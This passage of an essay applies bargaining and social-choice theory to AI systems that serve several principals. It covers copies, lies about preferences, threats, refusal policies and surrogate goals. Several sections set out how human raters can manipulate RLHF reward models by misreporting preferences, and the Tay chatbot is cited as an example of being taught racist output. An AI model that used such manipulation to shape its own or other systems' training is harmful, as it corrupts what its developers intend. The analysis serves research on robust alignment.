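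The recursion also takes a lot of computation. A group of n principals has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subgroups, including itself, and the recursion has to find the best outcome for each. With 30 principals there are about a billion subgroups, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰. Identical principals greatly reduce the number of distinct groups. Victor and the 99 selfish people need only 199, but real users aren't identical. We can estimate an average over groups from a random sample, as people often do for the Shapley value. A minimum is harder to estimate this way, because it may depend on a single group that the sample missed.

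### Copies

Suppose Alice wants as much as possible of a 100-acre estate to be forest, and Bob wants it to be farmland. With only the two of them, both baselines are 0 and they get 50 acres each. Then Alice adds a copy of herself. Without one of the Alices, the other would agree with Bob on 50 acres of forest, so each Alice's baseline is now 50. Bob's is still 0, because the whole estate would be forest without him. If f is the forest area in acres, the rule maximises (f − 50)² × (100 − f), which gives 83.3 acres of forest.

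| Copies of Alice | Bob's acres, Nash bargaining from (0, 0) | Bob's acres, Kosoy's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 25 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.8 |

With k copies of Alice, Bob's share is 1/(k + 1) under ordinary Nash bargaining from a fixed baseline, because Alice's gain enters the product k times. Under Kosoy's recursion, his share falls to 1/(k + 1)!, because each copy also starts from what the other copies have already gained.

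There can also be more than one hostile principal. One Victor who wants nobody to exist leaves each of 99 selfish people with 0.99, two leave them with 0.97, and ten leave them with about 0.58. If all ten had bargained from the first Victor's baseline of −99, the selfish people would have kept about 0.91. The rule therefore handles a lone fanatic very well, but a small organised group can do damage far out of proportion to its size.

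Other rules have the same weakness in a milder form. *Coalitional games in open anonymous environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) showed that an agent can manipulate the Shapley value and several other ways of dividing gains by posing as many agents. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies people who sell training data under several names. In its simplest case, two sellers' data is worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one seller splits their data between two accounts, and all three parts are necessary, that seller's share rises to 2/3. Under Kosoy's rule, Alice's first copy would raise her share to 5/6.

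Burnat and Davidson prove that no method can both pay exact Shapley values to whatever accounts appear and make such splitting unprofitable in every case. They propose grouping items that evidence shows to be duplicates and calculating shares for the groups. This catches copied data, but a clean split leaves no duplicates, so detecting one takes something like identity checks or links between accounts. For principals, the obvious evidence of duplication is a shared utility function. Merging everyone who has the same one would restore Bob's 50 acres but would also count a village of sincere forest lovers as one person.

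Charging for each identity would help deter copying if the fee were high enough. Alice's second copy gains her 33.3 acres, the third 12.5 and the fourth 3.3, so a modest fee would stop her from adding the fourth but do little to deter the second.

In the earlier discussion, Kosoy limited the users to people alive when the AI starts. Someone who wanted future people to count could still ask for that through their own utility function. The cut-off stops Alice from adding copies after the launch, but not before it. It also doesn't stop her from converting existing users. If she wins over one neighbour who had no view about the estate, Bob's farmland still drops from 50 acres to 16.7.

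## Misstated preferences and AI systems with several principals

Alice could enlarge her forest by adding copies of herself, but lying about her preferences is easier. The rules so far have mostly used the principals' real utility functions. A decision-maker usually has to ask the principals for these or infer them from behaviour, and a principal can mislead it either way.

In the earlier example of Bob's two projects, now without the device, his own project is worth 40 to him, but he says it is worth 80. If the decision-maker believes him, Alice and Bob actually receive the following.

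| Rule | Bob is honest (Alice, Bob) | Bob claims 80 (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's rule or CoCo value | 25, 65 | 5, 85 |
| ROSE value | 50, 40 | 10, 80 |
| Kosoy's rule | 45, 45 | 45, 45 |

Bob's claim threatens nobody and expresses no ill will, but he gains by exaggerating it. Each unit he adds gets him half a unit more under Nash's rule and a whole unit more under the ROSE value, which gives him exactly as much as he says he is giving up. The ROSE value gave him nothing for the device, yet it rewards this lie twice as much as Nash's rule does. This lie has no effect under Kosoy's rule, but a different one does. If Bob claims that not existing would be worth 30 to him instead of 0, he gets 60 and Alice gets 30.

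Fixed weights don't remove the incentive to lie. Suppose Alice's weight is very slightly larger than Bob's, so that honest reports lead to the shared project with no payment and Bob gets 30. If he falsely says his own project is worth 100 to him, the decision-maker picks it, so he gains 10 and Alice loses 60.

### Pretending to be somebody else

Stuart Armstrong gives a general argument in *Lying in negotiations*. Suppose a bargaining rule depends only on the disagreement point and the two utility functions. Alice reports her utility function honestly, and Bob knows what it is. An outcome is admissible if the rule would choose it for Alice and some possible partner. Bob can then get any admissible outcome by claiming the utility function of a partner for whom the rule would choose it. If the disagreement point is fixed, Bob can choose only among the outcomes that are admissible given that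 point, but this usually still leaves him a wide choice.

Under Nash's rule, the admissible outcomes are those that both sides prefer to disagreement. When Alice and Bob divide 100 with a fallback of (0, 0), Bob can reach nearly all of the outcomes that favour him with one family of lies. He cares only about his own money, but he claims that his utility is his money minus s times Alice's. If u1 is Alice's money, the rule maximises u1 × (100 − (1 + s)u1), which gives her 50/(1 + s).

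| Spite Bob claims (s) | Alice gets | Bob gets | Most he claims he would let Alice have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 4 | 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 9 | 5 | 95 | 10 |
| 49 | 1 | 99 | 2 |

With s = 9, Bob claims that he would rather have no deal than let Alice have more than 10, but he would actually accept an equal split. His report therefore commits him to refusing agreements he wants, only because this makes Alice settle for less. By Schelling's test this is a threat, even though Bob has never communicated with Alice. A filter that discards hostile preferences would stop this lie, but not his lie about his own project.

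### Distortion games

Economists model such lies as "distortion games". Each side reports a utility function, a rule turns the reports into an outcome, and each side judges the outcome by its real preferences. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) reviews the main results for Nash's rule and adds new ones.

In the simplest game, two people divide $100, and everybody knows that each just wants more money. Neither can pretend to be spiteful, so they can lie only about their attitude to risk. That lie still matters, because Nash's rule gives less to people who dislike risk. Suppose Alice gets a fraction a of the money and her utility is √a, while Bob's utility is his own fraction, 1 − a. The rule maximises √a × (1 − a), which gives Alice a third. If she claims to have the same attitude to risk as Bob, she gets half.

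Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed that when people may claim any degree of risk aversion, but not a taste for risk, each person does best to claim no risk aversion, whatever the other does. Both then make the same claim and split the money equally. Lying does little harm here, and many people would prefer this result to the one honest reports would produce.

Joel Sobel found that Nash's rule also gives honest people some protection against liars. If each person's reported utility is scaled from 0 for getting nothing to 1 for getting the whole $100, the rule gives each person at least 1/2 on their reported scale. So if Alice reports honestly, she gets at least 1/2 on her true scale, whatever the other person reports.

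But a liar can use the same guarantee. Gómez allows people to claim to like risk, and if the reports then fail to produce a proper bargaining problem, a coin toss decides who gets everything. Suppose Bob commits to a report first and claims a utility function that reaches 1/2 only at $75. The rule can no longer give him less than $75. Alice can accept $25, which is worth √0.25 = 1/2 to her, or force the coin toss, which is also worth 1/2. If she commits first, she can limit him to $50 in the same way. Gómez describes such a report as a threat not to agree, and finds that any split giving Bob between $50 and $75 can be an equilibrium.

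Sobel's guarantee is also weaker when people can claim to be spiteful. It then guarantees Alice half of the most she could get without leaving Bob, by his own account, worse off than with no deal. With s = 9, the most she could get is 10, so she is guaranteed 5, which is exactly what she gets. How much a liar can take depends on which lies the decision-maker will believe. If it knows that everyone wants only money, the result may be an equal split, but if it accepts any utility function, Bob can take almost everything.

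### The price of honesty

In a random-dictator lottery, nobody has a reason to lie. Bob's report matters only if the lottery picks him, and then it decides the outcome. But the lottery misses good compromises. In the earlier example without side payments, a lottery between Alice's favourite P (10, 4) and Bob's favourite Q (0, 10) is worth 5 to her and 7 to him, so both would prefer the compromise K (7, 8).

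Choosing K whenever both prefer it to the lottery would be an improvement, but it brings back a reason to lie. Suppose Q is worth 6 to Alice instead of 0. The lottery is now worth 8 to her, so she turns K down, and Bob gets 7 on average. But if he claims that his favourite is H, the disaster worth −90 to her, the lottery seems to be worth −40 to her. She then accepts K, and he gets 8 by pretending that he would ruin her if he were dictator. A parliament of delegates that relies on reported preferences can be manipulated in the same way.

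Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that this difficulty is general. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) states his theorem as follows. If a rule gives everyone a best report whatever the others do, it must be a lottery over two kinds of procedure: those in which one person chooses from a fixed menu, and those in which only two outcomes are possible. Armstrong similarly suspected that the only truthful bargaining rules are variants of random dictatorship, and that the more gains from trade a rule allows, the more a liar can exploit it.

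Gibbard's theorem assumes that people may have any preferences and can't make payments. With payments, a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism can make honest reporting each person's best choice by charging them for the loss their report causes the others. In the example with the two projects, Bob loses 10 because Alice wants the shared project, so she pays 10. Bob gains nothing by claiming that his own project is worth 100, because he would then have to pay 60 for Alice's loss. The device doesn't affect the price. Alice's 10 has to leave the group, because if it went to Bob, he would exaggerate his loss, as he did under the ROSE value. Alice ends up with 50 and Bob with 30, so Bob would rather do his own project and get 40.

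Armstrong lists some less drastic defences. People can try to discover a partner's real preferences from their history or, if the partner is a program, from its code. They can bargain with many partners at once, which makes it harder to find one lie that works on all of them. They can also hide their own preferences. Suppose the shared project is equally likely to be worth 60 or 30 to Alice, and Bob doesn't know which. Under Nash's rule he averages 57.5 if he is honest. If he knew her value each time, he could tailor his lie and average almost 75. Since he doesn't, he does best by claiming that his own project is worth about 60, which gives him an average of 67.5. A bigger lie would lose him the deal when the shared project is worth only 30 to Alice. Her secrecy therefore cuts his gain from lying from almost 17.5 to 10.

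### Ratings as votes

Most AI systems never ask anyone for a utility function. Developers usually train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters see two answers to the same request and say which is better. The developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, by assuming that a rater prefers answer x to answer y with probability

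1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Finally they train the language model to produce answers with high scores, while keeping it fairly close to the original.

This treats disagreement between raters as noise. If they really want different things, the reward model has to combine their preferences, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theorem that identifies the rule it uses. With unlimited data and the ability to give any score to any answer, the model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

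Suppose three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. B wins because nobody puts it last, although most raters prefer A. Now two of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B.

| Answer | Comparisons won, honest ratings | Comparisons won, two raters lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

A wins, and the liars get their favourite by pretending to dislike its closest rival. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), raters who understand the rule have an incentive to misstate their preferences in ways like this, so collecting ratings becomes a problem of designing incentives.

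Training can also magnify a small change in the scores. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × the gap in their scores), where β sets how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. If β is 10 and the gap is 0.5, the factor is about 148.

The result also depends on which answers are compared. If a slightly worse copy of A is added to the honest ratings, and everyone prefers A to the copy, then A wins 73% of its comparisons and B wins 60%. A overtakes B because of an answer that nobody ranks first. Range scaling is similarly vulnerable to options that nobody would choose. Halpern and colleagues think near-copies are especially likely with language models, which produce many versions of the same answer.

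Many developers replace the ratings for each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of these contests they win. A would then win even if everyone were honest. But a majority that wants to harm a minority would also win.

### One strategic rater

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much damage strategic raters can do. In its model, each of k raters scores an answer as a weighted sum of its features, using their own weights. The system tries to maximise the raters' average reward, but a rater may respond as if their weights were different.

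One of their examples has two raters and two features, which we can call jokes and detail. The first rater cares only about jokes and the second only about detail.

| Answer | Jokes | Detail | Total reward, honest | Total reward if the first rater claims to hate detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The lie changes the system's choice from a to b. The first rater's reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0. The first rater has nothing against detail and only pretends to hate what the other rater wants, which is the same lie spiteful Bob told. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie also defeats a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

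A single liar can do far more damage than this. In another of their examples, everyone but the liar wants a feature that only answer a has. Answer b has a tiny amount of what the liar wants and a great deal of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the liar claims to care enormously about the third feature, the system chooses b. The liar might gain 0.01 in utility while the others lose all of theirs, almost 1 in total.

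They then use Gibbard's theorem to show that any method that is completely safe from such lies achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total. Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite answer, and all of them like one other answer almost as much. This compromise is worth nearly 100 in total, while each favourite is worth about 1. A truthful method can't reliably find the compromise, just as the random-dictator lottery couldn't choose K. Raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

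Their own method does better by tolerating a small incentive to lie. It estimates every rater's weights and takes the median weight for each feature, allowing cautiously for errors in the estimates. If three raters give a feature weights of 1, 2 and −5, the average is negative but the median is 1, and the third rater can't change the median by claiming −500. If the system can adjust every feature independently and knows the reported weights exactly, nobody gains by lying. When it has to estimate the weights from n comparisons per rater, the most a liar can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Requiring independent features is a strong assumption, and it rules out the example where getting more jokes meant giving up detail.

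A median protects the system from exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, which is dangerous for a victim. Suppose one feature is how often the system uses Bob's device on Alice. Alice gives it a weight of −100, while Bob and a third principal, who each get a little pleasure from it, give it a weight of 1. The median is 1, so the system uses the device as often as it can. An average would have been about −33 and would have protected her. All three reported their weights honestly, so a rule that is proof against lies can still handle hostile preferences very badly. The method's guarantee of good results depends on the median being close to the average, which it isn't here.

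Other proposals try to limit the gain from lying rather than eliminate it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) requires that a group's favorite answer appear with a probability of at least a fixed fraction of the group's share of the population. It also caps the influence a group can gain by lying, and the cap rises with the group's share, so a small group can't take over. But if 1% of the population wants something horrible for everyone else, the first requirement gives them some chance of getting it.

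Payments could discourage misreporting here, as they do elsewhere. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that when groups submit their own reward models and the developer maximises total welfare without payments, groups usually gain by misreporting. A group can understate how much it likes one answer so that the model produces its favourites more often. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

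### Menus

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general description of truthful rules. In its model, an AI system makes many choices between two actions, and people's utilities are again weighted sums of features. The system's behaviour is summarised as an "impact", a list of how much of each feature it delivers compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is a weighted sum of the numbers in this list.

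A rule is truthful exactly when each person in effect gets their favourite impact from a personal menu that depends only on what the others report. This is like a shop with fixed prices, where you can pick whatever suits you, but nothing you say about your tastes will change the prices.

Voting separately on each of the system's choices meets this condition, and so does random dictatorship. Voting works because only the direction of a preference counts, so exaggerating it doesn't help. For random dictatorship, they prove that a single model can have the same average impact as the lottery, so nobody has to hand the system over to a randomly chosen person. But a hostile principal still gets his share of influence on average. If the lottery gives him a 1% chance of tormenting the others, the single model has to cause as much expected harm.

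The menu condition stops Alice from enlarging her own menu, but Bob's report may still shrink it. If he builds a device before anyone reports, he has already changed the set of possible impacts. A majority that enjoys using the device can then vote to use it without anyone being dishonest. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider limits on how much the system may harm any person or group, which would protect Alice from such votes, but they treat these limits separately from truthfulness.

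### Learning from what people do

A system could also watch what people do instead of asking them. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person while learning their preferences, for example from demonstrations. A multi-principal assistance game has several people, who may want different things. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, but each person wants to maximise their own.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, tested a standard learning method in a simulated 5-by-6 grid. Two people each demonstrated a path, and the robot worked out a single set of preferences from both. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two had similar preferences, but did better with a misleading path when the first person wanted something quite different, because that path pulled the robot back towards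 what the second person wanted. The later paper shows that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly, so we can't rely on the difficulty of the calculation to prevent manipulation.

The later paper proposes learning from work that matters to the people doing it. If Alice keeps whatever she earns during her demonstration, she loses some of those earnings by giving a misleading one. Suppose all rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, and each person cares more than M times as much about their own work as about what the robot does later. Lying then loses them more than it could gain, so honesty is best under any rule. Smaller losses from lying also help. In a vote with three people and three options, where the most popular option wins, a third of the possible utility functions give their holders a reason to vote strategically. If each voter also receives the value of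 the option they vote for, the proportion falls to a ninth.

Fickinger and colleagues illustrate this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day. The later paper suggests that they would have been much more careful if Tay had been learning from their work accounts.

This method assumes that lying makes the liar worse off and that people's demonstrations don't hurt each other. Bob's device breaks both assumptions. He can use it to demonstrate a taste for cruelty at no loss to himself, and Alice is harmed while the robot is learning. If he had only needed to fill in a form, his lie would have cost her money but caused her no pain.

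### Betting on beliefs

People who share an AI system may also disagree about facts. Harsanyi's theorem supports fixed weights when they have the same beliefs, but Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that fixed weights can be inefficient when their beliefs differ.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this before they see the cake.

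In general, they show that an efficient agent multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the agent has since observed. It also uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what would be good for that principal. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and the robot gives her the whole cake. Critch had already published a version of this theorem in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017).

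Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. If red and green are in fact equally likely, the bet is worth 15 to each of them on average, which is less than half a cake. The shifts in weight also multiply, so after five independent observations that each favour Alice by nine to one, her weight is about 59,000 times Bob's, and the system hardly takes his interests into account. Critch and Russell note that the arrangement works only if the principals still honour it after they have seen who won.

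Their theorem assumes that both principals know what the other believes. If Alice doesn't know Bob's beliefs, he can gain by lying about them. Suppose he claims to think that the two colours are equally likely. If the cake is green, his weight is then five times Alice's, and he gets all of it. If it is red, her weight is only 1.8 times his, and the robot cuts the cake in half, because it gives her everything only if her weight is more than twice his. Based on his real beliefs, Bob now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Based on hers, Alice expects 18, which is worse than always sharing the cake equally.

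Threats can enter in two places. First, the theorem doesn't specify the starting weights, so the principals have to bargain over them, and Bob can use his device to make threats in that negotiation. Second, he may also be able to make his own predictions come true. If he predicts that Alice's barn will burn down and then sets fire to it, the agent gives him more weight for having been right. Critch and Russell leave to future research the case where principals can still interfere after the agent starts work.

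### What a test with threats would measure

None of the experiments described here involved principals who could threaten one another. Fickinger and colleagues tested simulated people who mislead a robot, and Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their rules to real people's preferences on subjects such as kidney allocation and food charity. The other results are theorems about people who can misreport what they want or believe but cannot hurt anybody.

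A simple test would have a system settle the same dispute with and without Bob's device. People or AI agents could play Alice and Bob, with real rewards that depend on the outcome. The main measurement is how much Bob gains for each unit of harm he could do. He gains half a unit under Nash's rule when the fallback includes the device, and nothing under the ROSE value, so the result would show which rule the system resembles. A language model acting as mediator may not follow any known rule, and Bob's gain could then depend on how he words his demand.

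The test should also let Bob decide how much to spend on the device, since a system might ignore a threat once he has made it and still encourage him to prepare one. In some rounds, the harm should depend on whether Alice complies. In others, Bob should earn a reward for hurting her, but the system should not know whether the reward is real. Comparing these rounds with ones in which he only pretends to earn a reward would show how far the system shifts the outcome in his favor in each case.

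Finally, the test has to count the harm Bob actually does and the agreements that fail. It should also check that he gets at least 40 for giving up his own project, because a system that ignored all his demands would score perfectly on the device.

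## Threats from outsiders

Suppose Alice and Bob's joint decision-maker maximises the sum of their utilities. Carol, an outsider, threatens to wreck Alice's workshop, a loss of 80, unless she gets 20. Paying lowers the sum by 20 and refusing lowers it by 80, so the decision-maker pays, as it would for any demand below 80.

Alice might be a poor target on her own. If everyone knows that she never pays extortionists, Carol gains nothing by threatening her. But Alice's utility function doesn't include her policy of refusing. It assigns −80 to losing the workshop and −20 to losing the money, and it would be the same if she always gave in. A rule that takes only utility functions as input therefore can't take her policy into account. Even if Alice and Bob both refuse every threat when they act alone, the system that adds up their utilities will pay.

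Alice could try to include her refusal in the sum by reporting a disgust at paying that is worth −100 to her. The system would then turn Carol down. But a system that accepts such reports is also vulnerable to all the lies that Bob told earlier.

Pooling also gives Carol more targets. She needs only one principal who owns something she can easily damage. If each of 100 principals independently has a 2% chance of owning such a thing, the chance that at least one does is 87%. Carol can also extract more. If Alice has only 10 to spare, Carol can get no more than that from her, but the joint system can meet a larger demand by taking the rest from Bob. Bob may also be working with Carol. A rule that gives him nothing for owning his device still rewards him if he lends it to Carol and takes half of what the system pays her.

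### Refusing in proportion

The obvious fix is to give the joint system its own policy. It could refuse every deal it considers unfair, but it would then also reject unfair offers that aren't extortion. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* discusses a standard experiment in which one person proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If both refuse anything below what they consider fair, a disagreement over whether the fair share is $5 or $4.99 may leave them with nothing. If the responder accepts everything, a proposer who knows this will offer very little.

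Yudkowsky proposes accepting unfair offers some of the time, but rarely enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making them. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units and the responder thinks 50 each is fair. An offer of 40 leaves the proposer with 60. If the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6, the proposer averages just under 60 × 5/6 = 50, slightly less than a fair offer would have brought. The responder averages about 33, compared with 0 from always refusing. In general, if an unfair offer would leave the proposer with y, the responder accepts with probability just under 50/y.

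The acceptance rates that Arbital's page reports from one experiment look different:

| Offer, out of 100 | Highest safe acceptance rate | How often people accepted | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 96% | 48 |
| 40 | 83% | 79% | 47 |
| 30 | 71% | 45% | 32 |
| 20 | 63% | 27% | 22 |
| 10 | 56% | 20% | 18 |

People reject low offers much more often than the rule requires, which may be sensible when some other responders are too lenient. Suppose you accept offers of 30 out of 100 with probability 70%. A proposer who offers you 30 then averages 49, slightly less than the 50 from an even split. If lenient responders accept the same offer with probability 90%, the proposer averages 63 against them. Once more than one responder in 14 is lenient, offering everyone 30 earns more than offering everyone 50, so your 1-point margin no longer deters low offers.

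Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, extends the rule to threats. What matters there is how much the threatener would lose by following through. Suppose that wrecking the workshop would cost Carol c. If the system pays her 20 with probability p, she averages

20p − c(1 − p),

and she gets 0 if she leaves everyone alone. Threatening therefore gains her nothing as long as p is at most c/(20 + c). If c is 60, the system can pay in up to three cases out of four. If c is 5, it can pay in one case out of five. Bob's device costs nothing to use, so against a threat to use it the rule becomes a flat refusal. Samin recommends flat refusal as well when the system knows nothing about the other side's payoffs.

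In Samin's version of Chicken, the fair result is worth 2 to each driver, forcing the other to swerve is worth 5, and a crash is worth -100. The victim can give way 97% of the time without making the threat worthwhile, because a 3% risk of a crash lowers the threatener's expected payoff below 2.

The rule assumes a single offer. One commenter on Samin's post pointed out that a proposer can start with a terrible split and improve it a little after each refusal. If the responder judges each offer afresh, it will eventually accept an unfair one. The responder could refuse all later offers except fair ones, but then the proposer can ask for 90 first, get it about half the time, settle for 50 otherwise, and average about 70. Samin's answer is to reject early offers outright and apply the lottery only to the final one. The commenter objected that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons,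 such as learning that their alternatives are worse than they thought. A system that serves many users for years can rarely be sure that an offer from Carol is her last.

The system must also distinguish threats from warnings. Another commenter gave the example of a bank that will repossess your house if you stop paying the mortgage. That is a warning, and you would lose the house by ignoring it. But if the system gives way to warnings and natural hazards, extortionists have a reason to disguise their threats as one or the other. You should swerve for a boulder rolling down the road, but if everyone swerves for boulders, Carol will start sending them. Samin would swerve only for boulders that nobody sent to influence the driver. I think few would deny that this is the right distinction, but to apply it the driver has to work out where the boulder came from.

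### Capping what the other side may gain

The lottery refines an idea from Yudkowsky (2013), *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two programs play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Cooperating throughout gives them 12 each, and defecting throughout gives them 8 each. One program insists on a deal worth 9 to its partner and 14 to itself. The partner should refuse, even though 9 is more than the 8 it would get from mutual defection, because accepting would reward the demand. But it can safely accept a deal worth 10 to itself and 11 to the other, since the other would have got 12 by being fair. In general, an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other agent also gets less than its fair share.

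Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that each side should get what the other considers fair for it. If you think 50 each is fair and your partner wants 60 for itself and 40 for you, you get 40 and your partner gets 50. This wastes 10 units, where the lottery wastes about 17 on average. The objection was that your partner gets 50 however little it assigns to you, so a slightly spiteful or buggy partner would assign you nothing.

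Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, turned the principle into a general procedure for any number of players. Each player has a "fair set", which contains the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. It may include outcomes in which the player exploits others. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto efficient among those in every player's fair set.

It isn't obvious that any outcome lies in all of these sets. Garrabrant's proof goes as follows.

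1. Whatever the others do, each player must have some response that leaves it unexploited. If two responses qualify, so must every mixture of them, and the acceptable responses may not jump abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly.
2. Taken together, these responses turn any combination of strategies into a set of new combinations. A theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that at least one combination belongs to the set it produces.
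3. In such a combination, every player is already responding to the others in a way that leaves it unexploited. The combination therefore lies in every fair set.
4. Among all such combinations, take those that are best for the first player, then among these the ones that are best for the second, and so on. No mutually fair outcome improves on the result for one player without harming another.

Garrabrant illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. If both players object only to getting less than the other, both must cooperate with the same probability. The best such outcome is full cooperation, which gives each player 1.

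Now suppose each thinks that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. This would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each therefore caps the other at 0.8, and lowers the cap by 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. If both get u, the caps meet where

u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u),

which gives u of about 0.77. Each player asked for only 0.1 more than an equal split, and both lose more than twice that.

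A natural fair set for the system that faces Carol contains every outcome in which she gains nothing by threatening. Refusing her always satisfies the first condition, so the proof applies. But the cap limits only what Carol gains, so the fair set also includes outcomes in which she wrecks the workshop and gets nothing.

### Two sides that both refuse to move

Proportional refusal loses a lot of value when people disagree widely about what is fair. This can happen when both sides think they deserve more than half of the 100 units, even if the proposer demands exactly what it thinks it deserves.

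| Share each side thinks it deserves | Chance of a deal | Average waste |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0 |
| 60 | 67% | 33 |
| 70 | 43% | 57 |
| 80 | 25% | 75 |
| 90 | 11% | 89 |

A side can reduce the waste by moderating its idea of fairness, but if it does so whenever others refuse its offers, they have a reason to refuse more often.

Slow verification makes this worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026). Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes a while for either to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before learning that their demands are incompatible. Researchers call this a commitment race. Being able to read another agent's code doesn't necessarily prevent one. The Center's *Individually incentivized safe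 Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that this ability can also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

Samin doesn't think an earlier commitment should matter. The system can treat Carol's demand the same way whether she made it yesterday or bound herself to it years ago, and if she knows this, committing early gains her nothing. Commenters replied that Carol can reason the same way. She can adopt a policy of carrying out her threats regardless of her victims' policies and hope they adapt to her. In the comments on the research agenda, its author adds that Samin's argument shows only that Carol would be wrong to threaten a system she knows will refuse. She may have committed earlier, when she expected the system to give in.

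Decision theory left open which of them should give way in the case of Bob's device. According to Arbital's page, nobody has derived a formal solution from scratch in any plausible system. A designer who adopts proportional refusal therefore has good reason to expect fewer threats, but still has to plan for those that come.

### Giving threats something harmless to hit

A surrogate goal makes failed bargaining less harmful without changing how the agents bargain. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, proposed that an agent that fears for its life should also come to care, just as strongly, about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of killing the agent. If the agent refuses and the extortionist follows through, the sphere is made and the agent is not killed.

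Suppose that Carol demands 20, that the threatened harm is worth 80, and that the system refuses in 10% of cases, perhaps because it misjudges how serious she is. Carol always follows through when it refuses. Without a surrogate goal, the principals lose an average of 0.9 × 20 = 18 in payments and 0.1 × 80 = 8 in harm. With one, they still pay 18 on average, but the expected harm falls to 0. Carol's average gain is still 18 minus a tenth of her cost of following through, so she has no reason to object if the sphere costs her as much as wrecking the workshop.

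The system has to respond to the new threat as it did to the old one. This is hard because once Carol is threatening to make spheres, the principals would be better off if the system always refused, since they would then lose nothing. But if Carol expects this, she will go back to threatening the workshop. The system must actually weigh the sphere at 80, and the principals must be unable to persuade it to stop.

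The surrogate goal also shouldn't distract the system from its other work. Platinum spheres of that size don't occur naturally, so the goal normally has no effect. Baumann also considers a dormant version, in which the system objects to spheres only if somebody makes them to carry out a threat. The system would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which he expects to be difficult.

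### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies a more general version of the idea. Several players send delegates to play a game for them without knowing how the delegates will play it. A change to the delegates' instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every player at least as well off as the original instructions would have, so the players don't have to estimate how likely their delegates are to clash.

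In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each can claim it or hold back, and can do either with or without an army.

| With armies | Other claims | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Hold back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army beats one without, so by default both raise armies and risk a war. If neither has an army, rival claims are harmless and worth 1 to each country. The countries therefore tell their delegates not to raise armies, but to treat a clash of claims as being as bad as war. The delegates now face the same payoff table as before. If they play it the same way, the results are the same except that each country gets 1 where there would have been a war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise an armed country could invade an unarmed one.

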